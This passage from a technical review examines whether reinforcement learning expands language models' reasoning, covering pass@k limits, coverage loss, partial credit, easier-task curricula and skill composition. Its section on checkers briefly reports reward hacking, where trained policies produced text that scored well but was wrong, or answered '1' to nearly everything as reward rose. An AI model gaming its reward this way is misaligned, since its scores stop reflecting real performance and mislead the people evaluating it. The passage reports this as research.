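Liu and colleagues, who developed ProRL in 2025, explain the disappointing results differently. In Wen and colleagues' summary of their argument, earlier experiments may have covered a single subject and stopped before real exploration could begin. ProRL trains for much longer on varied tasks, with measures to keep the model's responses diverse. Liu and colleagues reported new patterns of reasoning after training, but also some loss of pass@k. They expect the largest gains where pre-training left the base model weak.

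The independent tests partly support them. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, ProRL kept its lead on three tasks, all from a set that ProRL's developers had identified as difficult for the base model. ProRL v2, which trained for 3,000 steps, also accounts for two of the five genuine physics wins that Yang found. But across the 16 recipes with a stated number of steps, longer training was barely associated with higher reach. The mix of tasks may matter more than the number of steps.

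*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* applies RL to much weaker models, using checkpoints saved while pre-training a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens. At the checkpoint taken after 4 billion tokens of pre-training, RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, and pass@8 and pass@32 also rose substantially. When a checkpoint was fine-tuned on one worked solution per problem before RL, pass@1 still rose but pass@32 fell. The paper concludes that fine-tuning narrows the model's responses and so causes the loss of coverage that others attribute to RL.

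Fine-tuning can't be the only cause of lost coverage, since the mathematics models in Yue and colleagues' tests lost it after going straight from pre-training to RL. The pre-training study also tested k only up to 32, and the base models in the earlier tests often needed more attempts than that to catch up. Format may also have contributed. The checkpoints couldn't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave them eight worked examples in the prompt, whereas RL rewarded correctly formatted answers. Some runs from the earliest checkpoints failed to improve, and RL straight after pre-training was less effective on harder competition problems. The study still gives good evidence that the starting checkpoint affects whether pass@k rises or falls, because the researchers varied the checkpoint while keeping the model family and training problems the same.

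Tools may also change the result. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) compares models that can retrieve information several times before they answer. On one category of tasks, the base model was slightly ahead on a single attempt (36.3% against 33.5%), but the RL model overtook it at around four attempts and led by about four points at 64. Usually, the base model overtakes the RL model as attempts increase. This result doesn't support the paper's further claim that RL solved problems outside the base model's reach "at any sampling budget", since the lead could still disappear beyond 64 attempts.

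### What pass@k cannot show

A base model's failure in k attempts doesn't show whether RL can solve a problem, because k failures set no lower limit on the probability of success. A base model would probably fail 8,192 attempts at a problem whether its chance per attempt was one in 20,000 or 10⁻⁵⁰. Training may well reach a problem at one in 20,000, but it has no realistic chance at 10⁻⁵⁰ unless the probability rises along the way. Sun and colleagues' model eventually solved puzzles that its base model had failed 128 times each. Some researchers nevertheless treat a base model's pass@k as a limit on what RL can achieve. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026), for example, describes it as "the upper bound of the solution space accessible to RL optimization".

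Success at large k is equally hard to interpret. If a base model solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts and the RL model solves it half the time, the problem counts as preserved. But a training run with a few hundred rollouts per prompt would probably never sample that rare success. The RL model most likely improved by learning from other problems, which is a more interesting result than "preservation" suggests.

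RL can lower a model's pass@k at large k even while teaching it to solve new problems. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 60 problems and practically no chance on another 40. RL teaches the model to solve 20 of those 40 half the time. It also makes the model 90% reliable on 30 of the original 60, but the model can no longer solve the other 30. Average accuracy rises from 3% to 37%, while pass@256 falls from 60% to 50%. From the pass@k curves alone, RL would seem only to have narrowed the model. Sorting the problems into Wu and colleagues' four categories would reveal the 20 gains, but not a better method for a problem that both models already solve.

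Lucky guesses at short answers also inflate pass@k at large k. On one probability test in *Beyond Pass@k*, with only 30 possible answers, the base model reached 100% with 8,192 attempts. To reduce this effect, Dragoi and colleagues propose a measure called Cover@τ, the share of problems on which a model's success rate is at least τ. Writing G(τ) for this share, they show that

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) G(τ) dτ.

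Pass@k is therefore a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, and the weight shifts towards thresholds near zero as k grows. At k = 256, 95% of the weight falls on thresholds below 1.2%, so Pass@256 gives almost no information about whether a model can solve a problem dependably.

On five mathematics tasks that differed from the training problems, a base model reached a success rate of at least 20% on 14.9% of problems and at least 80% on 1.1%. After GRPO, the shares were 22.7% and 12.0%. On one of these tasks, the base model solved many more problems than the trained model at thresholds below 1%, but its coverage had fallen sharply by the time the threshold reached 2.5%. Like a small k, a higher threshold excludes rare but genuine solutions, which matter most for judging whether RL can find something new.

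Token limits can distort the comparison between base and RL models in either direction. Even at 16,000 tokens, Yang's base models left between 7% and 18% of their physics attempts unfinished. RL under a tight limit teaches a model to keep its answers within that limit, which makes the RL model look better there. RL under a generous limit can instead teach a model to write longer answers, which puts it at a disadvantage under a shorter limit. After such training, one model finished 65% of its attempts within 2,000 tokens, down from 98%. Yang recommends comparing models at or above the limit used in training.

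### Why coverage shrinks

All problems share the same weights, so learning to solve one can make a correct solution to another less likely. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, call this negative interference. For a small update on response y to problem x, the change in the log-probability of response y′ to problem x′ is approximately

Δ ln π(y′|x′) ≈ η · A(x, y) · K,

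where η is the learning rate, A is the advantage of the sampled response, and K is the dot product of the gradients of ln π(y|x) and ln π(y′|x′). K measures whether the two responses pull the weights in similar directions. If it is negative, reinforcing y makes y′ less probable. If y is a failure and K is positive, suppressing y also suppresses y′, so a correct solution can become rarer because it resembles failed attempts at other problems.

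Problems that the model already often solves have the most influence on the weights. With eight rollouts, a problem with a 50% success rate produces both successes and failures 99% of the time, while one with a 1% success rate does so only 8% of the time. Training repeatedly reinforces successes on the first problem. The side effects of these updates make success on the second less likely, and the second rarely produces a success to offset them. As its success rate falls, training has even fewer successes to reinforce. Nguyen and colleagues call the result "winner-take-all".

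In one study, Qwen2.5-Math models and a Llama model were trained on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Average accuracy rose throughout, but pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps. Correct responses saved from the base model became steadily less probable as training continued. Pairs of checkpoints with more interference had larger falls in pass@128.

That correlation fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. The probability of a saved response falls whenever the policy changes its wording or length, even if the policy is just as likely to solve the problem. An intervention by Nguyen and colleagues gives better evidence. Their method, SELF, trains only on problems with a low success rate and penalises losing the base model's earlier behaviour. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, pass@k at large k rose during training with SELF and declined with GRPO. Because SELF changes both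 the choice of problems and the penalty, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sorts prompts by the frozen base model's behaviour, from easily solved to out of reach, and attributes the loss at large k to borderline prompts that the base model solves only occasionally. On these, RL can make the policy commit to a common wrong approach and abandon the rare correct one. This matches the change that Wu and colleagues saw in final answers. As ProRL's average accuracy rose, the entropy of its answers, which measures how varied they are, fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Its individual token choices became more uncertain, but varied wording doesn't help the model find the right answer to a problem once it has settled on a wrong one.

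Simple remedies have had limited success. Yue and colleagues raised the RL model's temperature until its token choices were as varied as the base model's, and its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Increasing rollouts per prompt from 8 to 32 also helped a little. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, which is meant to keep the policy close to the base model, left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

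Further training need not reduce coverage. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with both *DAPO* and supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. On a set of 675 olympiad problems, with 256 attempts each, *DAPO* gained 25 problems and lost 61, while fine-tuning gained 49 and lost 25. On Minerva, *DAPO* scored higher with a single attempt (40.8% to 36.0%), but fine-tuning scored higher with 256 (66.9% to 55.2%). The worked solutions gave the model correct reasoning even for problems where all its own rollouts might have failed.

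## Step probability and a moving starting point: how training reaches what it could not sample

A base model's failures show only where training starts. RL can reach behaviour that the base model would practically never produce, for two reasons. First, a very improbable response may consist of steps that are each quite likely. Second, RL draws its samples from the current policy, which may already be far better than the base model.

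### Likely steps in an unlikely response

Suppose a task takes T steps, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. A complete attempt succeeds with probability p^T, so the first success takes p^(−T) attempts on average. For the earlier example of twenty steps at 50% each, that is about a million attempts.

Suppose a checker confirms each correct step as soon as the model writes it, and the model can keep that step and continue from there. Each step then takes 1/p tries on average, so the whole task takes an average of T/p = 40 tries. Each try is a single step, whereas a million complete attempts contain about 21 million steps.

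The saving comes from keeping the correct steps. If the checker caught every mistake immediately but the model had to restart from the first step each time, it would still need about 2.1 million tries, the average number of coin flips it takes to get twenty heads in a row.

GRPO with an outcome reward has no such checker, so it would need about a million rollouts to get one success on this task. But improvements in the steps multiply, so if training raised the success rate of each step from 50% to 60%, complete success would become 38 times as likely.

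*Sparse but Critical* found that most of the RL model's top tokens were already plausible under the base model. At positions where the *DAPO* recipe had clearly changed Qwen2.5-32B's next-token probabilities, only about 5% of the RL model's top tokens had a base probability below 1%. With SimpleRL, a more conservative recipe, almost none did. About 30% of the *DAPO* model's top tokens at those positions were already the base model's top tokens. Excluding these, the share below 1% is closer to 7%.

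A response can be improbable even when each choice in it is plausible. To raise the base model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to the *DAPO* model's 44%, the researchers had to insert about 280 of the RL model's tokens into each response, or 7.8% of its length. If a solution depended on twenty of these choices, each with a base probability of 30%, the base model would make all twenty about once in 29 billion responses. Real solutions evidently have less strict requirements, since accuracy rose gradually as the researchers allowed more insertions.

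The rare tokens may matter more than their small share suggests. Seven percent of 280 tokens is about 20 per response, and the experiment doesn't show how many of them a correct solution needs. The base model already got 8% of its attempts right, so these results are better evidence of how RL improves an existing ability than of how it finds a very rare one.

### Sampling from the current policy

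GRPO samples from the current policy, so the base model's success probability applies only to the first batch of rollouts. After that, the chance of success depends on what the model has learned in training so far, including from other tasks.

The model that gets each step right half the time has almost no chance of learning the twenty-step task directly. But on a five-step task made of the same kind of step, it succeeds once in 32 attempts, and about 40% of groups of 16 rollouts contain a success. If training on five-step tasks raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, the model will solve the twenty-step task 12% of the time, even though it has never practised on one.

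| Chance of getting each step right | Success on 5 steps | Success on 20 steps | Groups of 16 with a 20-step success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | 1 in 1,050,000 | 1 in 66,000 |
| 60% | 7.8% | 1 in 27,000 | 0.06% |
| 70% | 17% | 1 in 1,250 | 1.3% |
| 80% | 33% | 1.2% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 87% |

Training on the long task can begin well before the success rate on each step reaches 90%. At 70% per step, one rollout in 1,250 succeeds on average, and Sun and colleagues generated that many rollouts in less than two training updates.

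The example assumes that a step is as reliable in a long task as in a short one. If each step in the long task were right only 80% of the time, the success rate would fall from 12% to 1.2%, but one group in six would still contain a success.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) found something similar in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*. Their task uses a star-shaped graph, with several branches leading out from a central node. The prompt lists which nodes connect, and the model has to write the path from the centre to the end of a given branch. On graphs with ten branches of ten nodes each, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never found a correct path during ordinary RL. A model that followed a random branch without error would be right one time in ten, so the base model probably couldn't trace a branch of that length. After RL on graphs with five branches of five nodes, a model solved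 about 65% of the ten-by-ten graphs without having trained on any.

The same reasoning applies when each step is rare. Suppose a strategy depends on three discoveries, each with a probability of one in 10,000 once the model has made the one before. The base model makes all three in one of every trillion attempts, on average. If training can reward each discovery and make it routine before moving on to the next, each takes about 350,000 rollouts, using the 35/p estimate from small models. All three then take about a million. If training rewards only the last discovery, the first success takes a trillion attempts on average.

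Training therefore needs some useful signal before the first complete success. The signal can come from judging individual steps, from partial credit for the result, or from easier tasks.

### Judging individual steps

Some algorithms estimate the value of a step by sampling. VinePPO, for example, stops a response before and after each step and samples several continuations from both points. If more continuations succeed after the step than before it, the step gets credit.

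This doesn't help when successes are extremely rare. In the twenty-step example, a continuation can succeed only if every step before and after its starting point is correct, so its overall chance of success is still one in a million, the same as for a fresh attempt. If no continuation succeeds, the estimated value is zero everywhere and no step gets credit.

Prakash and Buvanesh observed this on the ten-by-ten graphs. They tested four methods, including VinePPO and a plain variant of GRPO, and none ever solved the task. All four learned a smaller version, with three branches of three nodes, which the base model already solved about 20% of the time. The implementations therefore worked, and the methods most likely failed on the larger graphs because they had no initial successes to learn from.

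One of the other methods, Rewarding Progress, uses a separate model to write the continuations. Prakash and Buvanesh gave it two helper models that could already solve 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. At least half of the steps then received a nonzero score, but the policy still never solved the task, and its responses often degenerated into repeated words or characters. The researchers suspect that the helpers were too different from the policy. Some steps are useful only to a model that can continue from them correctly.

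The remaining method, best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, trains the model to succeed at least once in N attempts, which should encourage variety. But when nearly every attempt fails, its updates very strongly discourage the failed responses. With a weak KL penalty, the model again ended up repeating characters. A stronger penalty kept training stable, but the success rate stayed at zero.

Checking each step against a known correct solution avoids these difficulties. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) generated arithmetic word problems for which a program could check every step. They trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied GRPO to problems with 11 to 14. Rewarding correct steps as well as the final answer raised single-attempt accuracy on problems with 15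 to 20 operations by 4 to 5 percentage points over rewarding the final answer alone. The gain is modest partly because the final-answer reward already worked on the GRPO training problems.

Even a small error rate in the checker can ruin a long solution, and the checker has to be more reliable when correct steps are rarer. If the model gets half its steps right and the checker accepts 1% of the wrong ones, 82% of finished twenty-step solutions are correct throughout. If the checker accepts 10% of the wrong steps, only 15% are. If the model gets just one step in ten right, the same 10% error rate means that about three finished solutions in a million are correct throughout.

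RL can also exploit a checker's errors. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems without using the correct answers. In one comparison, they tested rewards from each of three neural networks that other researchers had trained to score reasoning. With each network, accuracy fell from about 53% to between 0% and 2.2% within 30 to 40 training steps, presumably because the policy had learned to write text that scored well without being correct.

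### Partial credit for the result

Partial credit can provide a signal without judging the reasoning. Sun and colleagues tested this with DELTA, a collection of programming puzzles. In the Manufactoria puzzles, a program sorts robots that carry strips of coloured tape. One kind of instruction removes the colour at the front of the tape and uses it to select the next instruction, while another adds a colour at the end. A typical puzzle asks for a program that accepts a robot only if its tape contains the sequence green, green, red, blue, blue. The researchers invented both the programming language and the puzzles, so the base model can't have seen solutions during pre-training.

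The base model had solved none of the test puzzles, and RL with only a pass/fail reward had stalled. With partial credit alone, the average score rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test.

After a warm-up with partial credit, Sun and colleagues switched to the pass/fail reward. The 450-step plateau and sudden rise described earlier came after this switch, and the trained model solved all the test puzzles.

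GRPO's arithmetic suggests why switching from partial credit to a pass/fail reward matters. Suppose that in a group of 16 programs, eight pass half the tests, seven pass 90% and one passes all of them. With partial credit, the complete solution gets an advantage of +1.4 and each near miss gets +0.9. Together, the seven near misses have over four times the weight of the complete solution, so training mostly produces more near misses. With a pass/fail reward, the complete solution gets +3.9 and all the others get −0.26. Partial credit can bring the policy close enough to find complete solutions occasionally, and the pass/fail reward then makes them common.

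Very few successes may have been enough to start this process. If 0.01% of programs had passed every test during the plateau, its 345,600 rollouts would have included about 35 complete solutions. In the small-model experiments by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, half of the runs learned with about that many, although the threshold may differ for a 4-billion-parameter model.

The published figures don't show how much the warm-up raised the success rate. Before training, the rate was probably below one in 4,300, and after training with partial credit alone it was below one in 10,000. Both figures are upper limits, so they can't be compared. The evidence that the warm-up helped is that the success rate rose sharply when training included it, whereas training without it stalled. A 14-billion-parameter model from another family showed the same long plateau and sudden rise on these puzzles.

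Sun and colleagues also found ways to shorten the plateau. In one, they saved successful responses and added up to three of them to the group when the same puzzle came up again. The rise began earlier but was less steep, probably because the saved responses came from older versions of the policy. In another, they also showed the model the tests its program had failed and let it continue writing. This also started the rise earlier but made training less stable.

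Partial credit fails if a higher score doesn't lead towards a complete solution. For example, a program that rejects every robot passes every test in which rejection is correct. On a harder set of Manufactoria puzzles called PREPEND, the share of tests passed rose slightly and levelled off, while complete successes stayed at zero.

In the worst case, the reward keeps rising while performance collapses. In one comparison, Ye and colleagues rewarded responses for agreeing with the most common answer in their group and for using the required format. The average reward rose from 1.35 to almost the maximum of 2, while accuracy fell from 44% to 2.4%. By the end, the model answered "1" to nearly every problem.

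### Easier tasks

Easier tasks let a model earn full rewards for skills it needs on harder ones. Prakash and Buvanesh's plain algorithm had failed when they trained a model only on ten-by-ten graphs. When they used the same algorithm on an equal mixture of five-by-five and ten-by-ten graphs, the model learned to solve the ten-by-ten ones.

Easier tasks help only if they require the skill that the hard task needs. When the researchers mixed in graphs with only two branches of five nodes, the average reward levelled off at about 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the mixture and none of the hard half. It often explored just two branches before answering, which is all the easy graphs required. Mixing in graphs with five branches of two nodes also failed. The model could solve these by looking up a single connection, and it never learned to follow a branch to its end and go back if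 it was the wrong one.

It isn't always obvious beforehand which easier tasks will help. Sun and colleagues compared two sets of intermediate puzzles, similar in difficulty, as preparation for the colour-sequence puzzles. One set asked for programs that recognise repeating colour patterns, and the other asked for programs that read the tape as a binary number and compare it with a threshold. After training on the pattern puzzles, the model went on to master the colour sequences almost completely, but after the number puzzles its success rate stayed low. This is probably because the pattern puzzles, like the colour-sequence puzzles, involve finding a pattern in the tape.

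When Prakash and Buvanesh trained a model on a mixture of the hard graph and all three kinds of easier graph, it learned to solve everything in the mixture. Developers may therefore be able to include every difficulty they have instead of choosing among them, though some rollouts would be wasted. But this result comes from one small model on one artificial task, and a mixture can't help if the model can't learn the missing skill from any of the tasks in it.

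The difficulty of the training problems matters as well as their content. Zhang and colleagues trained copies of their arithmetic model on four ranges of problems, then measured pass@128, counting an attempt as correct only if every step was right. The base model had learned from problems with 2 to 10 operations. It could sometimes solve problems with 11 to 14 operations within 128 attempts, but almost never those with 15 to 20.

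RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 both on that range and on the longer problems, by up to 42 percentage points. Problems with 7 to 10 operations offered little new to learn, while those with 17 to 20 were too hard for the model to solve often enough. On problems within the pre-training range, RL raised single-attempt accuracy but never pass@128, regardless of which problems it trained on.

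These results help explain why other studies disagree. The base models tested by Yue and colleagues could already solve most benchmark problems given enough attempts, which left little room for pass@k to rise. Sun and colleagues chose puzzles that the base model couldn't solve and provided a way for training to reach solutions. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from very small models and one kind of arithmetic problem.

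The right level of difficulty also changes as the model improves. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing problems that the model usually fails on a single attempt but can solve within k attempts, and repeating the selection during training. Problems the model could not solve at first can enter the training set once it solves them occasionally.

Developers can also move the starting point before RL begins. Zhang and colleagues compared RL alone with training on worked solutions to problems with 11 to 14 operations followed by RL, using the same total computing budget. The combination scored 10.8 percentage points higher on problems with 15 to 20 operations.

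### How far a skill carries over

All these routes depend on learning from one problem helping with another. Otherwise, each problem has to supply its own successes.

Ye and colleagues followed 3,795 problems on which the base model's first eight attempts all failed. During training with their own method, OM-GRPO, the model solved about 65% of them at least once. OM-GRPO gives a response more reward when more of the group's responses share its answer, but it doesn't directly reinforce the answer tokens. It can therefore update the model even when every answer in a group is wrong.

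The 65% figure alone is weak evidence of learning. A model with a constant 2% chance of solving each problem would fail all of its first eight attempts 85% of the time, yet it would solve 62% of those problems at least once in six more rounds of eight attempts. The average accuracy on these problems is stronger evidence, because it reached about 49%, far more than extra attempts at a constant 2% could produce.

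Even so, some of this gain may not come from better reasoning. The method also rewards the model for putting its answer in the required format, so some of the problems may have become solvable because the grader could now read the answers. Eight failures also show only that the model's initial chance of solving a problem was probably below about 31%, so many of these problems may never have been very hard for it.

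A model may need some earlier experience of a setting before RL can carry a skill over to it. Zhang and colleagues pre-trained models on long arithmetic problems in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, and varied how many two-operation problems they included from another, such as teachers in a school. They then applied RL to short and long problems in both settings. When the second setting made up 0.1% of pre-training or less, RL failed to carry the skill over. When it made up 1%, the models learned to solve even 20-operation problems in that setting.

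Sun and colleagues measured carry-over in more detail on another DELTA task, in which the model writes a program to predict the path of a bouncing object. They trained the model on six kinds of basic problem, such as a rotating container or added gravity. The base model could already solve some of these, so they used a pass/fail reward from the start. Success on the training problems jumped to about 70% at around step 200.

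| Test problems | Success rate after RL |
|---|---|
| New problems at the training difficulty | 70–85% |
| Slightly harder | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | below 10% |
| New combinations of two trained features | 60–70% |
| Special scenes with perfectly repeating motion | near 0% |

After training on moving containers and gravity separately, the model could handle scenes that combined them, although it had almost never solved such combinations before RL. Sun and colleagues think this worked because a program can combine the code for the two features without a new idea. Scenes with perfectly repeating motion need a different approach, based on recognising the conditions under which the path repeats, and RL on the ordinary scenes barely helped with them.

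## Composition: whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to join skills it has

A model may have every skill a problem needs and still fail to combine them. An atomic skill is a single operation that the model can do when asked for it alone, such as reversing a word or removing its vowels. Composition means doing several such operations in sequence, each on the result of the one before. To remove the vowels from a reversed word, the model has to identify the two operations, do them in the right order and apply the second to the result of the first.

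The earlier twenty-step example assumed that the model attempts every step. A model that usually stops after one step can perform each operation perfectly and still almost never finish the task.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, distinguish length generalisation, in which a model repeats a familiar procedure more times, from compositional generalisation, in which it arranges familiar steps in a new way. Adding up thirty numbers after practising on ten is length generalisation. The model trained by Sun and colleagues generalised compositionally when it combined its skills in handling moving containers and gravity.

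### String functions, learned one at a time

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed a task that let them control which skills a model had before RL. The model they trained was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string, such as one that removes repeated neighbouring letters and turns "tihess" into "tihes". Each function had a meaningless name, such as func_16, so the model couldn't guess from its name what the function did.

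In the first stage, the researchers showed the model the code of one function at a time, asked it to predict the output for a given string, and kept the correct responses. They then deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples, so it had to learn what each function did from its name alone.

The researchers then trained three copies of the model with RL, using a pass/fail reward and still keeping the code hidden. One copy trained on single functions, another on two-function compositions such as func_2(func_16(x)), and the third on a mixture. They built the test problems from functions they had kept out of RL.

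After RL on single functions, the model solved about 90% of single-function test problems, but fewer than 25% of problems with two functions and almost none with three or more. After RL on two-function problems, it solved 64% of the two-function test problems, and its accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on problems with three functions and from 1% to about 15% on problems with four. It had never practised on more than two functions together, and none of the test functions had appeared in RL, so it can't have memorised the combinations. But accuracy still roughly halved with each extra function, so the model hadn't learned a fully reliable procedure.

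RL on compositions also changed the kinds of mistake the model made. Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the responses to three-function problems. Before this training, more than half of the failures ignored the composition, for example by working through only one function, and more than a third misread how the functions fitted together. After RL on two-function problems, the model never ignored the composition, and most of its remaining failures came from applying a single function wrongly.

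Some of this carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, such as 95 + 18 − 14 = 99. The researchers also taught a model the basic skills of Countdown before RL, then applied RL only to the string task. The model solved 17% of three-number puzzles without RL, 20% after RL on single string functions, and 35% when RL included compositions. On four-number puzzles, the version trained on compositions solved about 6%, and the others solved almost none. Another model that had learned to compose string functions but had no Countdown training failed completely. RL on strings evidently taught the model something about handling tasks with several parts, but the model still needed the basic skills of the new task.

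### Why copying successes worked less well

Yuan and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning on the same two-function problems. They sampled responses from the model, trained it to imitate the correct ones, and repeated the cycle several times. Accuracy reached only 15% on two-function test problems and never exceeded 2.6% on problems with three functions.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, offer an explanation based on a different task. Rejection fine-tuning imitates everything in a successful response, including mistakes that happened not to matter, whereas GRPO also learns from failures. Suppose that n of the G rollouts in a group succeed, and that some habit appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. GRPO then strengthens or weakens the habit according to the sign of

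k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n).

A response that skips a string function can still be correct if that function would have left the string unchanged. Suppose that in a group of 16 rollouts with four successes, two of the successes and nine of the failures skip a function. Rejection fine-tuning would train the model to imitate the two successes that skip. GRPO would discourage skipping, because it is more common among the failures (nine of 12) than among the successes (two of four).

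### An experiment with the opposite result

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman's *Select and Improve* (2026) found that RL could extend a model's ability to join problems but couldn't create it. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic modulo 11, in which numbers wrap around after 10, and replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols to make the task unfamiliar. Some problems gave a starting value and a list of operations to apply, while others gave the final result and asked for the starting value. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 2,048 worked solutions with two to five operations each.

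RL was good at making these chains longer. One version of the model had learned only to work backwards, undoing one operation at a time. Its accuracy was 39% on problems that asked for the starting value after six to nine operations. RL on problems of that length raised its accuracy to 96%, while RL on problems with two to five operations lowered it to 26%. Training therefore had to include chains longer than those the model had already learned.

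RL also taught a model when to use each method it had. A version already trained on both forward and backward solutions at first chose between them at random. Within about 40 training steps, it learned to match the method to the problem, and accuracy on the longer problems eventually rose from 47% to 96%. A version trained on only backward solutions stayed at about 12% on problems that required working forwards. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new method emerge in these runs.

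They then joined whole problems together, so that the answer to one became an input to the next, and applied RL to chains of three to five problems. When the fine-tuning data had included two-part chains, RL raised accuracy substantially. Without those examples, RL didn't improve accuracy, even though the model could solve each kind of problem separately. This model could already carry a value through five arithmetic operations, but it evidently hadn't learned from that to pass an answer from one problem to another.

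### Whether a complete solution ever appears

Qu proposes two measurements, made before RL, that help explain the conflict. Primitive coverage is the model's accuracy on the least reliable of the atomic skills a problem needs, with each skill tested alone. Full-solution support is its pass@k on the whole problem. A model with high primitive coverage and low full-solution support has the necessary skills but rarely combines them.

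To create this situation, Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, wrapping around after 9. Applied in that order, they turn 48210 into 82104 and then 12104. Each test problem needed two to four operations, including at least one of each kind, and a program checked every intermediate string. Some copies of each model also received 100 or 300 worked examples of mixed sequences before RL.

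| Model, after learning both operations | Mixed examples | pass@1 before and after RL | pass@64 before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 4.6% → 31.1% | 7.3% → 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 300 | 19.2% → 86.8% | 53.3% → 97.1% |
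| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 50.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 54.8% → 97.9% | 63.3% → 99.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 300 | 96.0% → 98.9% | 98.7% → 99.8% |

Every model in the table performed each operation almost perfectly when tested on it alone. Without mixed examples, none of them solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, and RL then failed for both Qwen models. It worked for Gemma, which seems to contradict the idea that RL needs some initial successes.

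Results on the training prompts resolve the contradiction. Before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of its 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 samples. If it solved each of those only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000 samples. At that rate, the 9,600 samples on the test problems would contain no success about 64% of the time, so Gemma could easily have a pass@64 of zero even though it could produce complete solutions. But this evidence comes from one model, and Qu looked for the successes after seeing the result. The same count for the two Qwen models would strengthen the explanation.

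The idea fits the two larger studies too. Yuan and colleagues trained on the shortest possible compositions, and their starting model already had a high pass@k on two-function problems, so RL had correct compositions to reinforce. After RL on the mixture, the trained model's lead over the starting model on two-function problems shrank with more attempts. On five-function problems, the lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. RL seems to have made short compositions reliable, and the model could then use the same procedure on longer ones.

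Krishnamurthy and colleagues instead trained on chains of at least three problems. Without two-part examples to start from, their model probably produced few or no correctly joined solutions. Running RL on two-part problems in their task, without worked two-part examples, would test this explanation.

The models also differed, which could matter. Abdulsalam and colleagues point out that a large pre-trained model may already have learned patterns of composition, so RL in the string experiment may have strengthened those patterns. An 8-billion-parameter model was probably trained on a lot of code with one function call inside another. The finite arithmetic task used a smaller model, and its symbols and format were much less familiar.

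### Which arrangements a model learns first

In Countdown, each arithmetic operation is one step, so an expression shows how a model has joined its skills. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three and four numbers. With 32 attempts, the models solved 68% to 75% of five-number puzzles and 41% to 45% of six-number puzzles.

These results show length generalisation. To test whether the model could also learn new arrangements at a familiar length, the researchers removed every training puzzle based on the pattern A/B + C, including four-number extensions such as A/B + C + D. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to use the missing patterns, first with three numbers and then with four. The base model could already write expressions in all these forms but very rarely used them on the puzzles that required them, even with 512 times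 the training budget. RL therefore taught the model when a pattern was useful without any practice on that pattern.

Some arrangements were harder than others. These two expressions both use four numbers to make 24:

- (9 − 3) × (5 − 1) is balanced, because each side of the main operation needs one calculation.
- 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) is right-heavy, because all the other calculations come after the main operation.

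When the main operation was division, the smallest model's expressions were correct 88% of the time if balanced, 77% if left-heavy (with the longer calculation first) and 61% if right-heavy. The largest model reached 91%, 83% and 80%. With subtraction, the largest model's right-heavy expressions were correct slightly more often than its left-heavy ones, so the disadvantage of right-heavy expressions may fade in larger models.

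The usual way of generating puzzles could have produced this order by itself. It can produce A + B + C + D in 120 ways but A/(B − C/D) in only one, so the simple pattern appears far more often in training. Park and colleagues avoided this imbalance by first choosing a pattern, with each chosen nearly equally often, and then finding numbers to fit it.

They attribute the difficulty of right-heavy expressions to planning, because the model has to write "8 ÷" before it has written the expression in brackets. But models trained with supervised fine-tuning also write from left to right, and they learned the patterns in a different order, so left-to-right writing can't be the whole explanation. With RL, models may simply learn first the arrangements they find most easily by trial and error.

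### Practising skills separately or together

Practising skills separately is often poor preparation for a model that needs to join them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared separate and combined practice on five common ways of organising data in a program, such as arrays and search trees. In a single-operation task, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task might continue by deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

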